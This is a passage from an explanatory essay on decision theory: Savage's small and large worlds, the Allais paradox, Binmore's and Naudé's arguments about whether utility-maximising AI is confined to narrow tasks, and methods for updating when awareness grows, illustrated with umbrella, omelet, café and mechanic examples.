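# Can utility-maximising agents match human general performance in open real-world environments?

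## What do "utility-maximising", "open environment" and "human general performance" mean?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the standard version, the agent gives each possible outcome a probability and a utility, which is a number for how much it wants that outcome. It then chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched such a theory in 1926. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived part of it from axioms in 1944, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in 1954. Economists adopted the theory to model how people behave, and many AI researchers adopted it to describe how an intelligent machine should behave.

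Savage meant expected utility theory for "small worlds", decision problems whose possibilities the agent can go through in advance. The economist Wim Naudé has argued that AI built on the theory can therefore manage only narrow tasks. Whether he is right depends heavily on what counts as maximising utility, what counts as an open environment, and which humans the machine has to match. People in the debate use all three expressions loosely.

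### Expected utility

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the later edition of his 1954 book, breaks a decision problem into states, acts and consequences. A state is a way the world may be, an act is an option open to the agent, and a consequence is what the act yields in that state. A utility function gives each consequence a number, higher for consequences the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act f is then

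EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where the sum runs over all the states s, P(s) is the probability of the state, f(s) is the consequence of the act in that state, and u is the utility function.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* works through the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a long walk.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
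|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

Both the order of the utilities and the sizes of the gaps between them matter. Suppose the walker minds the rain less, and the utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands. The ranking has not changed, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the better choice changes from taking the umbrella to leaving it.

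### What the two theorems assume

The exact utilities matter a great deal, so they need some justification. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived them from choices between lotteries. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. She is offered either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, and she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is three in four, then Bangkok has utility 0.75.

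Their theorem takes the probabilities as known, as they are to a player in a casino. It also assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in four ways:

- Completeness: the agent can rank any two lotteries, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if she likes C at least as much as B, and B at least as much as A, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
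- Independence: mixing the same third prize into two lotteries, at the same odds, does not change which one she prefers.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if she ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. That function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

Outside the casino nobody hands out the probabilities. Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives horse racing as the usual example. Savage therefore let the agent's choices reveal her probabilities as well as her utilities. *On rereading Savage* (2021) has a simple illustration: if John will pay up to $25, and no more, for a bet that returns $100 if Donald Trump wins re-election, he is acting on a probability of 0.25, whether or not he knows it. (Reading the probability off the price assumes that each dollar is worth the same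 to him. Savage avoided this by comparing bets with the same prize. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails thinks heads more likely.)

Savage's conditions again include a complete and transitive ranking. The most disputed condition is the sure-thing principle, under which an agent choosing between two acts ignores any state in which both have the same consequence. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet these and a few more technical conditions, they follow expected utility, with a single probability function and a utility function that is again unique apart from its zero and unit. These assumptions are demanding because the agent must have preferences over every possible assignment of consequences to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

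The humans whom the machines are supposed to match are not consistent utility maximisers either, because they break the conditions fairly reliably. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents with a hundred numbered tickets. Most people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. When the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the option with the $2,500 prize. The change was identical on both sides, so no utility function over the dollar amounts can reproduce the pair of choices. Savage gave inconsistent answers of this kind when he met Allais in Paris, and according to Binmore he revised them once he had learned of the inconsistency.

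### Three things called "utility-maximising"

Imagine three walkers who all set out with an umbrella on the same grey morning.

One of them remembers the table, multiplies the numbers, compares 5 with 4 and picks up the umbrella. She is an explicit maximiser, an agent that computes the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest. Before she starts, she needs a list of states, their probabilities and a utility for every consequence.

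Her neighbour carries the umbrella out of habit and has never calculated anything, but his choices over the years are consistent enough that an observer could write down probabilities and utilities that fit them all. That makes him an as-if maximiser, which is all the two theorems require. *Decision Theory*, an entry reprinted on Encyclopedia.com, presents expected utility as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures and says that a rational agent may not even have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* add that the probabilities and utilities an observer assigns need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, though they tentatively favour the view that they usually are.

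The last walker is a robot that engineers trained by reinforcement learning. During training it tried many actions and after each one received a number, called the reward, which was high if it arrived dry and low if it arrived soaked. The training procedure adjusted the robot's internal settings to make actions that had earned more reward more likely. This pushes reward up, but we can't infer from it what the robot has learned. The robot may have learned something like the earlier walker's table, or only a rule such as "dark clouds, take umbrella", which would work badly in a country where dark clouds seldom bring rain.

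AI researchers also use an older pair of terms that doesn't correspond exactly to explicit and as-if maximisers. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers define and test agents, describes deliberative agents, which keep an internal symbolic picture of their surroundings and reason over it, and reactive agents, which only have rules that link a condition to an action. A purely reactive agent cannot be an explicit maximiser, but it can be an as-if maximiser within the range of situations its rules cover.

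Much of the dispute over utility-maximising AI comes from confusing these meanings. An agent can have consistent preferences without using a table, as the habitual umbrella-carrier does. So if nobody could fill in the table for an open-ended job, that is a problem for explicit maximisers, but it doesn't show that no agent with consistent preferences could do the job. Similarly, showing that a system weighs outcomes by expected utility requires evidence about what its training produced, not just the fact that a company trained it on reward.

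The as-if sense also has its own weakness, because it can be stretched to fit apparent counterexamples. Some defenders of the theory answer Allais by describing the outcomes in more detail. They describe winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 as "nothing, with regret", and regret is worth avoiding. Under that description, the people in the experiment may be maximisers after all. Similarly, if "prefers" just means "chooses", every agent has complete preferences, because it always ends up doing something. So the claim that an agent behaves as if it maximised utility has little content until someone specifies what counts as an outcome.

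A commercial product can be called an "AI agent" whether or not it maximises utility. Lassiter and Bent quote two definitions, neither of which mentions utility. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines an agent as a system whose large language model directs its own steps and use of tools.

### Small worlds, large worlds and open environments

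Savage introduced his restriction with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" means that the agent surveys every act, state and consequence beforehand and commits to one complete plan. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" means that the agent leaves some questions until they arise. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses these proverbs to define a world as small if the agent can always look before it leaps, and large if it contains some bridges that the agent cannot cross before coming to them.

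Savage's everyday example of a small world is making an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth may be good or rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two states give six consequences, from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five wasted eggs. If the cook also does not know whether one rotten egg ruins an omelet, Savage doubles the states from two to four. This approach handles her ignorance as long as she can name what she does not know.

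Savage gave a picnic as an example of a large world. He thought nobody could plan one on the look-before-you-leap principle, even after narrowing the possibilities as far as is reasonable. A planner will think of rain and late guests, but probably not of a swarm of bees or a friend who arrives with bad news, and either of those could change what she wants to do with the afternoon.

Binmore reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world. This slightly overstates Savage, who used those words about the look-before-you-leap principle taken to its extreme, where a person would choose a single plan covering every detail of her life. He thought that people in practice pick a small world out of the large one and apply the principle only there. He admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing the small world, and left it to judgment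 and experience.

An open or open-ended environment here means one where, as with Savage's picnic, nobody has fixed the tasks, the relevant facts or the available actions beforehand. Chess is harder to classify. Savage grouped it with the picnic as something beyond human power to plan in full, while Binmore treats any game as a small world almost by definition. Both have a point. The rules of chess fix every legal position, so a player could in principle list them all, but no player can examine the whole list. More computing power helps with chess, but it does not obviously help with planning a picnic, where there is no such list.

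"Small" and "large" describe the model of the decision problem, not the size of a neural network. A network with a trillion parameters faces a small world when it plays noughts and crosses, while a child alone in a strange town faces a large one. Savage gives the example of a dozen eggs, any of which may be rotten, which makes 2¹² or 4,096 possible states. A cook who cares only about the one brown egg can model the same eggs with two states, each combining 2,048 states of the larger model. Savage called the extreme case the grand world, an idealised description that leaves out nothing that matters to the agent.

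Small-world methods can still be useful in large worlds. Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, a reply by Leonard Savage's son to two critics of the theory, compares arithmetic with accounting. An accountant needs to know that 1 + 1 = 2, but that isn't enough, because accountants must also watch for fraud and money laundering.

### Matching human general performance

An agent can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still perform very badly. Binmore describes a roulette player who bets consistently on the numbers she feels lucky about. Her bets reveal probabilities that differ from the wheel's, but she violates no axiom, because the axioms require consistency but not accuracy. Human-level performance is a claim about results, so it needs separate criteria. Four seem necessary: breadth, an environment that nobody has prepared for the agent, comparable time and help, and a stated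 level of human skill.

Breadth is the hardest to test. Lassiter and Bent describe one of the wider efforts, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which combines nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) across web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. They object that each benchmark still measures a specific capability. The nine benchmarks also leave out most of what people do, such as repairing a roof or settling a dispute between neighbours. An average score can also overstate how general an agent is, since the agent may do seven jobs in ten perfectly and be unable to start the other three.

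An open environment leaves the worker to clean the data, choose the tools and decide what counts as success. If the testers have already done these things, the test leaves out part of the work. Some navigation tests are closer to an open environment because they place the agent in a building it has never seen, with instructions in ordinary language, though the testers still set the destination.

Navigation research also takes efficiency into account. Its usual score gives full credit only to an agent that reaches the goal by the shortest route, and half credit to one that takes a route twice as long. Comparisons with people need a similar adjustment, because an agent that succeeds on its fiftieth attempt, or after a supervisor has rescued it twice, has not matched a person who did the job on the first attempt without help. The agent and the person should also have comparable equipment. An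 AI agent usually runs inside a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns, so the person should have a browser and a notebook.

Whether an agent matches human general performance can depend on which humans it is compared with. In a hypothetical test, an agent completes 60 of 100 varied tasks in a working week. Typical adults with the same time and tools complete 45, professionals who each attempt only the tasks from their own trade complete 80 between them, and the best experts in each trade complete 95. The agent outperforms typical adults but falls well short of the professionals. The scores of 80 and 95 combine the work of specialists in different trades, so an agent that reached 80 would have more range than any individual human. An employer filling one job would care little about that range and would compare the agent with the professional she could otherwise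 hire, on the tasks of that job.

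## Why might an expected-utility model that works in a small world fail in a large one?

Every small-world model leaves something out, which can cause two kinds of trouble. The model may be too coarse, covering all the possibilities but lumping together situations in which the same prize is worth different amounts. Or it may omit a possibility, so that something happens to which the agent never gave a probability. Savage analysed coarseness and found that an agent can satisfy all his axioms and still reveal the wrong probabilities. Binmore is mainly concerned with omission, because it removes the usual justification for Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

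### Coarse models

Savage compared each small world with the grand world, his idealised complete description of the world. A small-world state is a group of grand-world states, as in his example of the dozen eggs. A small-world consequence, however, is a grand-world act, because what the agent gets from it still depends on facts that the small world ignores.

*Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds* (Drechsler, 2012), a doctoral thesis on Savage's theory, explains this with an example from Shafer's *Savage Revisited* (1986). The cook making the six-egg omelet has a guest who can tell whether eggs are less than 36 hours old. An omelet made only from eggs that fresh is called a "Nero Wolfe omelet". "Six-egg omelet" is a final result in the small world, but in the larger world it is like a lottery ticket that yields a Nero Wolfe omelet if the eggs are fresh and an ordinary one if they are not.

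Leaving out freshness need not do any harm. Suppose that a Nero Wolfe omelet has utility 10 and an ordinary one 6, and that fresh and stale are equally likely whether or not the sixth egg is rotten. The cook can give "six-egg omelet" the average, 8, and treat the other consequences in the same way. She will then rank her acts exactly as she would with the longer list of states.

Savage called a small world a real microcosm if it meets two conditions. The utility of each small-world consequence must equal the expected utility of the grand-world act it stands for, and each small-world event must have the same probability as in the grand world. A small world that fails either condition is a pseudo-microcosm. According to Drechsler, Savage proved that the utilities always match if the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, but realised that the probabilities may differ.

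An expected-utility model can rank bets correctly while using the wrong probabilities. Suppose rain and dry weather each have a probability of 1/2, and a betting kiosk pays winners in tokens. A café next door buys the tokens for $2 each when it rains and $1 each when it is dry, and each dollar is worth the same to the owner. An engineer tunes a program to choose among the kiosk's bets until it ranks them by the average money they bring in. The program's model includes the weather and the number of tokens, but not the café's prices. It stores a probability of 2/3 for rain, instead of 1/2, and a utility of 1.5 for each token.

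| Bet | Average takings at the café | Expected utility in the program's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens if it rains | 1/2 × $20 = $10 | 2/3 × 15 = 10 |
| 10 tokens if it is dry | 1/2 × $10 = $5 | 1/3 × 15 = 5 |
| 10 tokens in any weather | $10 + $5 = $15 | 15 |

The columns agree for every other bet too. If a bet pays r tokens in rain and d tokens in dry weather, the average takings are

1/2 × 2r + 1/2 × d = 1.5 × (2/3 × r + 1/3 × d)

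and the right-hand side is the expected utility for an agent that gives rain a probability of 2/3 and values tokens equally in all weathers. The program's choices therefore satisfy the axioms, and anybody who reads its probabilities off its choices will find 2/3 for rain. (Strictly, Savage's axioms need infinitely many events. Adding bets on a finely graded spinner, whose result does not affect the price of tokens, would supply them without changing the numbers.)

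The example fits Drechsler's account. A token handed over in any weather brings in $1.50 on average, which is the utility the program gives it, so the utilities agree. But the program's probability of rain differs from the true chance of 1/2, so its model is a pseudo-microcosm.

The program's wrong probability costs the owner nothing at the kiosk, because the program still picks the most profitable bet there. But she can lose money if she moves it to a bookmaker who pays in dollars. A bet that returns $10 if it rains is worth $6.67 at the program's probability of rain but only $5 at the true one. If the bookmaker charges $6, the program buys the bet and loses an average of $1 each time.

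The program could have had a perfect record at the kiosk even if its probability of rain was wrong. Its choices there depend only on probability multiplied by value, which is twice as high for rain as for dry weather. A program that gave rain a probability of 0.8 and valued tokens twice as highly in dry weather would have made the same choices, because 0.8 × 1 is also twice 0.2 × 2. The owner could find the error by counting rainy days, if she thought to check, but she could not check the probability of a one-off event this way.

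The kiosk violates an assumption of Savage's theory. In *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, Gaifman and Liu point out that utility in the theory depends only on the consequence, not on the state in which the agent gets it. The theory therefore requires, for every consequence, an act that delivers it in all states, such as one that produces a good six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu prove that two acts with constant consequences are enough, at least for gambles with finitely many outcomes. This makes the theory much more realistic, but it would not help the program, because "one token in any weather" and "no tokens in any weather" look like two constant acts, and bets built from them reveal 2/3 again.

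Savage held that the right small-world probabilities were the ones that matched the grand world. This test works for the kiosk, where somebody can write down the larger model and compare, but it is much less useful in general. Drechsler objects that every model must leave something out, while any detail might matter, so it is unclear what the grand world could be. She quotes Shafer, who called it "an outrageous fiction" and remarked that nobody can verify whether small-world probabilities agree with it.

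A small-world model can also leave out a related gamble. An employee may find shares in her own firm attractive when she judges the purchase by itself. But the shares are likely to fall just when she is most likely to lose her salary, so the purchase is riskier for her than it looks. *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* shows more generally that Savage's axioms make expected utility the best rule inside a small world only if its lotteries are independent of those in other small worlds. Otherwise, the axioms lead to more complicated formulas for judging a gamble in isolation.

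### Possibilities that nobody examined

Binmore begins his criticism by asking why anybody should want consistent probabilities. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. On Binmore's reading, Savage valued consistency because working towards it improves a person's judgment. Binmore illustrates this with an imaginary decision-maker, Alice, who starts with little more than gut feelings. For every course that events might take, she asks herself what probabilities she would hold after living through it. Her answers will probably contradict one another, so she adjusts them, according to how much she trusts each one, until they are consistent.

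Once they fit, she can calculate all of them from a single prior, the probabilities she holds before seeing the evidence, by Bayes' rule:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

where H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. In this account the rule is a book-keeping tool that saves Alice from memorising thousands of separate answers, because she has already done the thinking. Modern Bayesians usually proceed in the opposite direction. They start with a prior and let the rule produce the answers.

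For dice and roulette wheels, the rule needs no such preparation. Binmore's example is a bet that a die will show three or less, where Alice learns that the number is odd. If she deletes the even numbers from a long record of throws, about two-thirds of the remaining throws will be ones and threes, so the rule's answer of 2/3 is a frequency. For bets outside such games, Savage derived the rule from the sure-thing principle, but Binmore argues that the derivation is convincing only if Alice has already examined everything she might learn.

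Even a modest problem can require a great deal of examination. If twenty yes-or-no questions bear on a decision, and each may turn out yes, turn out no or stay open, Alice could be in any of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states of knowledge. A fast computer might work through them all, but that would not help with a twenty-first question that nobody has thought of.

Suppose a café owner's takings have fallen, and she considers two explanations, rain with a probability of 0.8 and a rival's sale with a probability of 0.2. She then notices that takings were also low on dry days, which she considers 5% likely if rain is to blame and 80% likely if the sale is. Bayes' rule gives rain a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the sale a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the probability of the sale rises to 0.8, and she cuts her prices. In fact, takings fell because the council closed the road around the corner.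 Her arithmetic was correct, but it left her fairly confident in a false explanation because she had not considered the true one.

When she finally sees the barriers, she cannot use the rule to work out what to do next, because she never gave road closures a probability. She could have included "something else" as a possible cause from the start, but to use it she would have needed to know how likely it was to produce low takings on dry days, and that depends on what the cause is.

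A sensible owner would now rethink the whole problem, and she might change her mind about explanations that were on the list all along. Binmore thinks this would be irrational for someone who had examined every possibility beforehand, since she would already have taken the new fact into account, but that anyone else would be foolish to refuse. He gives the credit crunch of 2007–2008 as an example of a large-scale surprise. He also rejects the reply that experts should just think harder in advance, because nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once.

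Bayesians often answer worries about priors with theorems showing that an agent's probabilities approach the true ones as evidence accumulates. Binmore notes that these theorems assume a finite list of states and a prior that gives every state some chance. The road closure was not on the café owner's list, so the theorems don't cover her case. She also can't avoid the problem by giving equal probabilities to everything she knows nothing about, because that method requires the right list of states first. Dry weather gets 1/2 if her states are "rain" and "dry", but 1/3 if she adds "snow".

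Binmore makes an important exception for priors when similar ones have worked well in similar problems, though he describes this use of past experience as an imperfect substitute for Alice's preparation. This exception is probably the one that matters most for AI systems, because any expectations they have come from enormous records of past cases. The difficulty, which the kiosk program's owner also faced, is then whether the new problem is similar enough to the past ones.

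Shafer holds that people construct small worlds rather than find them, and that an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy. It compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance, and how convincing it is depends on how similar the two are. The analogy seems quite good for the walker with the umbrella, because the weather has few relevant states and long records. It is poor for Savage's picnic, and Shafer allows that other kinds of argument may then be more persuasive. The limits of the theory are therefore a matter of degree, and an analogy can be close in one part of a problem and useless in another.

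### From small worlds to narrow AI

Naudé applies the restriction on Savage's theory to machines in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* (2023) and a 2024 book chapter. He argues that AI systems are confined to small worlds because they are built on expected utility theory, which applies only there. In practice, this limits them to narrow applications such as chatbots and search engines. Narrow systems can still be unsafe, but he thinks this confinement makes alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend without doing harm, less urgent.

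Naudé argues that AI is built on expected utility, on the grounds that AI systems are always optimising something. He treats reward, value and loss functions as equivalent to utility functions. A loss measures how wrong a network's output was during training, and Naudé treats it as negative utility. One common loss is –ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. This loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5, so training that lowers the average loss makes the network give more probability to correct answers.

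Such a training procedure can fairly be said to maximise something, but the loss scores the network's outputs and doesn't give the network a ranking of outcomes in the world. A trained image classifier doesn't choose among acts at all. Whether trained systems acquire utilities of their own is a separate question.

Naudé also cites more direct evidence from Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, who modelled 200 image-classifying networks as utility maximisers that give up some utility to acquire information. They predicted the networks' performance with over 94% accuracy without retraining them. This is decent evidence that the networks behave as if they maximise utility, but it does not show that they calculate expected utilities. The test also involved sorting pictures into fixed categories, which is a very small world.

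The claim that expected utility holds only in small worlds is closer to what Savage and Binmore believed, but they were discussing when the theory is justified. Binmore would abandon only the idea that Bayesian theory is the one rational way to decide in every situation, and he keeps it as a modelling tool that is arguably as good as any other. A method can do well in a setting where no one has proved it rational. If the kiosk program moved to a town where the café paid $1.90 in rain and $1 in dry weather, its probabilities would still be wrong, but it would choose almost perfectly.

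Naudé does allow for agents with limited computing power. In one version that he presents, an agent starts with a probability p₀ of choosing each option and moves to a new probability p, and the move has a cost:

cost = Σ p × ln(p / p₀)

where the sum runs over the options. Going from 50–50 between two options to 90–10 costs about 0.37. If an option had no chance at the start, however, giving it any chance now costs an infinite amount. So the formula can represent an agent that thinks slowly about a known list of options, but not one that adds to the list. On omission, at least, Naudé's doubts about the theory survive his own refinement of it.

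Even if both premises were true, it would not follow that AI is confined to narrow uses. The small world in which the theory applies is the training problem, with its fixed data and loss. The trained system then acts outside that world, where its performance depends on what it learned. Naudé himself describes the human brain as a means to the survival and transmission of genes. Evolution produced animals that can deal with picnics and credit crunches to some extent, although neither was specified in advance. If a narrow training process implied a narrow system, the same reasoning would wrongly imply that human abilities are narrow too.

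Training sometimes does produce a narrow agent. Naudé reports simulations by Kuriksha in which artificial agents learned by reinforcement how much of their income to save. Agents that had learned to save well in a poor environment saved badly when moved to a rich one, and vice versa. This result supports Naudé's conclusion better than his premises do, because it measures what happens when an agent leaves the setting in which it learned. But the simulations cover only one kind of agent and one decision, so they do not establish what more broadly trained systems can do.

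Chatbots are an awkward example for Naudé. Their training task is narrow, since a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, but their use is not obviously narrow. People ask the same chatbot to debug a program, explain a tax form and plan a funeral, and its makers did not list those tasks beforehand. We can't infer what a chatbot can do from the narrowness of its training task. To show that chatbots are narrow in use, Naudé needs evidence about their performance, which the theory of small worlds cannot provide.

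The same applies to his remark that AI, unlike humans, cannot yet cross a bridge when it comes to it. He wrote this about the systems of 2023, and his reason was that they follow the Bayesian approach. But a chatbot chooses each reply after seeing the last message, and an AI agent in a harness can change its plan when a step fails. Both leave some questions until they arise, though how well they answer them has to be measured.

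In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, a paper on how people use AI advice, Benk and Sokol (2026) repeat the restriction on Savage's theory, stating that expected-utility maximisation applies only to small-world problems. They describe a hiker who consults an AI tool at a fork in the trail, in fog and with a thunderstorm approaching. The tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one, but that path has no trees for shelter, the storm gets worse, and the hiker slips and injures her head. The tool was right about the question in its model, but the hiker's problem also included shelter, wet ground and whether to walk on at all.

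Benk and Sokol conclude that researchers should stop judging AI advice mainly by whether people trust it to the right degree, since this assumes a fixed problem with a correct answer. They suggest that AI could still be useful in large worlds by helping people work out their goals and alternatives. So they accept Naudé's premise about expected-utility theory but do not draw his conclusion about AI.

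### Can the agent simply refine the model?

A Bayesian can reply that every model is an approximation, and that an agent can add states to a model that proves too crude until it is good enough. Savage himself recommended this for the cook who does not know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelet. Some problems are too large to model whole, such as how much public money to spend on climate change over the next twenty years. Drechsler interprets Savage as advising agents to reduce such a problem to a smaller one that the available information can support.

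This reply fully resolves the kiosk case, where adding the café's prices to the model restores the probability of 1/2. It also fits how engineers work. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the design of an aircraft's flight control system as an example of a large-world problem, because the operating conditions are so complex and uncertain. Manufacturers build such systems anyway, and the systems mostly work.

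In a large world, it is hard to know when a model includes enough detail. In the earlier umbrella example, rain had a probability of 0.6, and taking the umbrella beat leaving it at home by 5 to 4. Suppose the walker now adds wind to the model. Half of the rain comes with a gale that destroys the umbrella, leaving her wet and carrying a broken umbrella, with a utility of –2. Taking the umbrella then scores 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × (–2) + 0.4 × 5 = 2.9, and leaving it still scores 4, so she should leave it. She then adds strong sun, which accounts for half of the dry weather. An umbrella that doubles as a parasol is worth 8 in the sun, and going without one is worth only 4. Taking it now scores 3.5 and leaving it 2.8, so she should take it after all. Each refinement improved the model, but the walker can't tell from the latest table whether adding another row would reverse the answer again.

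Binmore compares the problem to one in geometry. Euclid's rule that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees works very well for a field but fails badly on the scale of the globe. If a triangle joins the North Pole to two points on the equator a quarter of the way round the world from each other, its angles add up to 270 degrees. A surveyor can safely use Euclid's rule in a field because she knows the geometry of a sphere and can calculate how small her error is. A decision-maker in a large world usually has no larger model to check hers against, so even if she knows that her model is an approximation, she can't tell how good it is.

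An agent also tends to refine its model only after being surprised. The café owner can add road closures to her list of states once she has seen the barriers, but her old probabilities do not determine the new ones. Several researchers have proposed formal ways to refine a model. Gyntelberg and Hansen, in *Subjective Expected Utility Theory with "Small Worlds"*, let the list of states depend on the context. Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, examine when an agent whose awareness grows over time has an adequate model for a given decision.

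The Bayesian reply therefore gives agents a good reason to use expected utility outside small worlds, but it does not guarantee that the method will work there. People manage without such a guarantee, since they cannot examine every possibility either. Whether a machine can manage as well depends partly on how it detects that its model has failed and what it does next.

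## What decision methods are proposed for worlds that cannot be fully modelled?

The café owner who finds the road closed still has to decide what to do about her prices, although her old model gave road closures no probability. She could add the closure to her model and rescale her old probabilities. She could use ranges of probabilities instead of exact ones. She could weigh the benefit of more thinking against the time and effort it takes, and stop when it is no longer worthwhile. Or she could drop the model and follow a simple rule. Decision theorists have developed all four methods. They compete less than it seems because they make up for different shortages: of foresight, evidence, computing power and data, respectively.

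### Adding a possibility to the model

Suppose a car won't start, and a mechanic is certain that the cause is either the battery (probability 0.6) or the starter motor (0.4). A colleague then mentions that rats sometimes chew through cables, which had never occurred to her. If she gives this new explanation a probability of 0.2, she has 0.8 left for the other two.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that an agent in the mechanic's position should keep her old probabilities in the same proportion. The probability of a battery fault becomes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and that of a starter motor fault becomes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which keeps the ratio at 3 to 2. They named the rule "reverse Bayesianism" because it runs Bayes' rule backwards. If the mechanic later rules out rats, Bayes' rule returns the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4.

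Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, builds a similar rule into Savage's theory. Savage kept the lists of states and consequences fixed, but Dietrich lets both change. In his example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may not think of a tsunami at all, or may treat "a tsunami" as a single possibility without considering which direction it would come from. Dietrich's theory covers both cases.

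He proves that an agent whose preferences meet six conditions maximises expected utility both before and after its awareness changes, and revises its model in three ways:

- It multiplies the probabilities of all the old events that survive by the same factor, as the mechanic did with 0.8.
- It changes the utilities of surviving outcomes only by moving the zero and rescaling the unit.
- It leaves enough probabilities untouched throughout, which play the part of known odds such as those of a fair coin.

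If awareness never changes, the six conditions reduce to Savage's. Dietrich's result therefore extends Savage's theory, and it removes the objection that expected utility gives no guidance once an agent is surprised.

However, none of this gives the mechanic a reason to choose a probability of 0.2 for the rats. If she had given them 0.05, the battery would have 0.57 and she should check it first. If she had given them 0.5, the battery would have 0.3 and she should probably start with the cables. The rule preserves the ratio in both cases. In Dietrich's model, the modeller also specifies what the agent can conceive of in each situation, so the theory describes an agent's beliefs before and after a discovery but not how the agent makes the discovery.

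Philosophers have also challenged the part that the rule does settle. In Anna Mahtani's counterexample, a guest hears someone singing in the shower of a flat where he believes only the landlord and one tenant, Bob, live. Suppose he gives Bob and the landlord a probability of 0.5 each. "A tenant is singing" then also has a probability of 0.5, because Bob is the only tenant he knows of. He then realises that there may be a second tenant, and gives that person 0.2. If he keeps Bob and the landlord equal, at 0.4 each, "a tenant is singing" rises to 0.6, above the landlord's 0.4. If he keeps "a tenant is singing" equal to the landlord, at 0.5 each, Bob falls to 0.3, below the landlord's 0.5, so he can't preserve both ratios.

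Dietrich's version of the rule handles this case because it applies only to events that cover the same underlying states as before. "Bob is singing" meets that condition, but "a tenant is singing" does not, because it now covers the second tenant as well. The guest can see this once he has thought of the second tenant, so the example seems to show that the rule needs careful wording, not that it is wrong.

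Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson raise a more serious problem. In one of their cases, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which he hadn't considered. The party would explain the visit innocently, so he should now think an affair less likely relative to friendship. The new possibility changes the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones, which the rule forbids.

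A defender of the rule could reply that the man first adds the party to his list, keeping the old ratio, and then quickly learns something from it by ordinary reasoning. This saves the rule, but it then covers far fewer changes of belief, because people often think of a new possibility at the same moment as they see its bearing on the old ones. The café owner, for example, discovers road closures by seeing the barriers. Binmore's view that she may then sensibly rethink her old explanations fits Steele and Stefánsson's case better than it fits a fixed ratio.

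### Ranges of probabilities

If the mechanic has no basis for choosing 0.2, she could refuse to choose a number. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that this can be more rational than making one up. They imagine a public health official who must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause some deaths itself, and nobody knows either risk exactly. The official will have to face bereaved parents whatever she decides, and a probability invented to satisfy a set of axioms would do little to justify her decision to them.

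Gilboa and colleagues describe two common ways out. The official can fall back on a default, as doctors do when they follow common practice unless they have a good reason not to. Or she can be cautious and choose the option with the best worst case. In its usual form, worst-case choice starts with a set of probability functions instead of one. The agent works out an act's expected utility under every function in the set and values the act at the lowest result:

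V(f) = the minimum, over every P in the set, of Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

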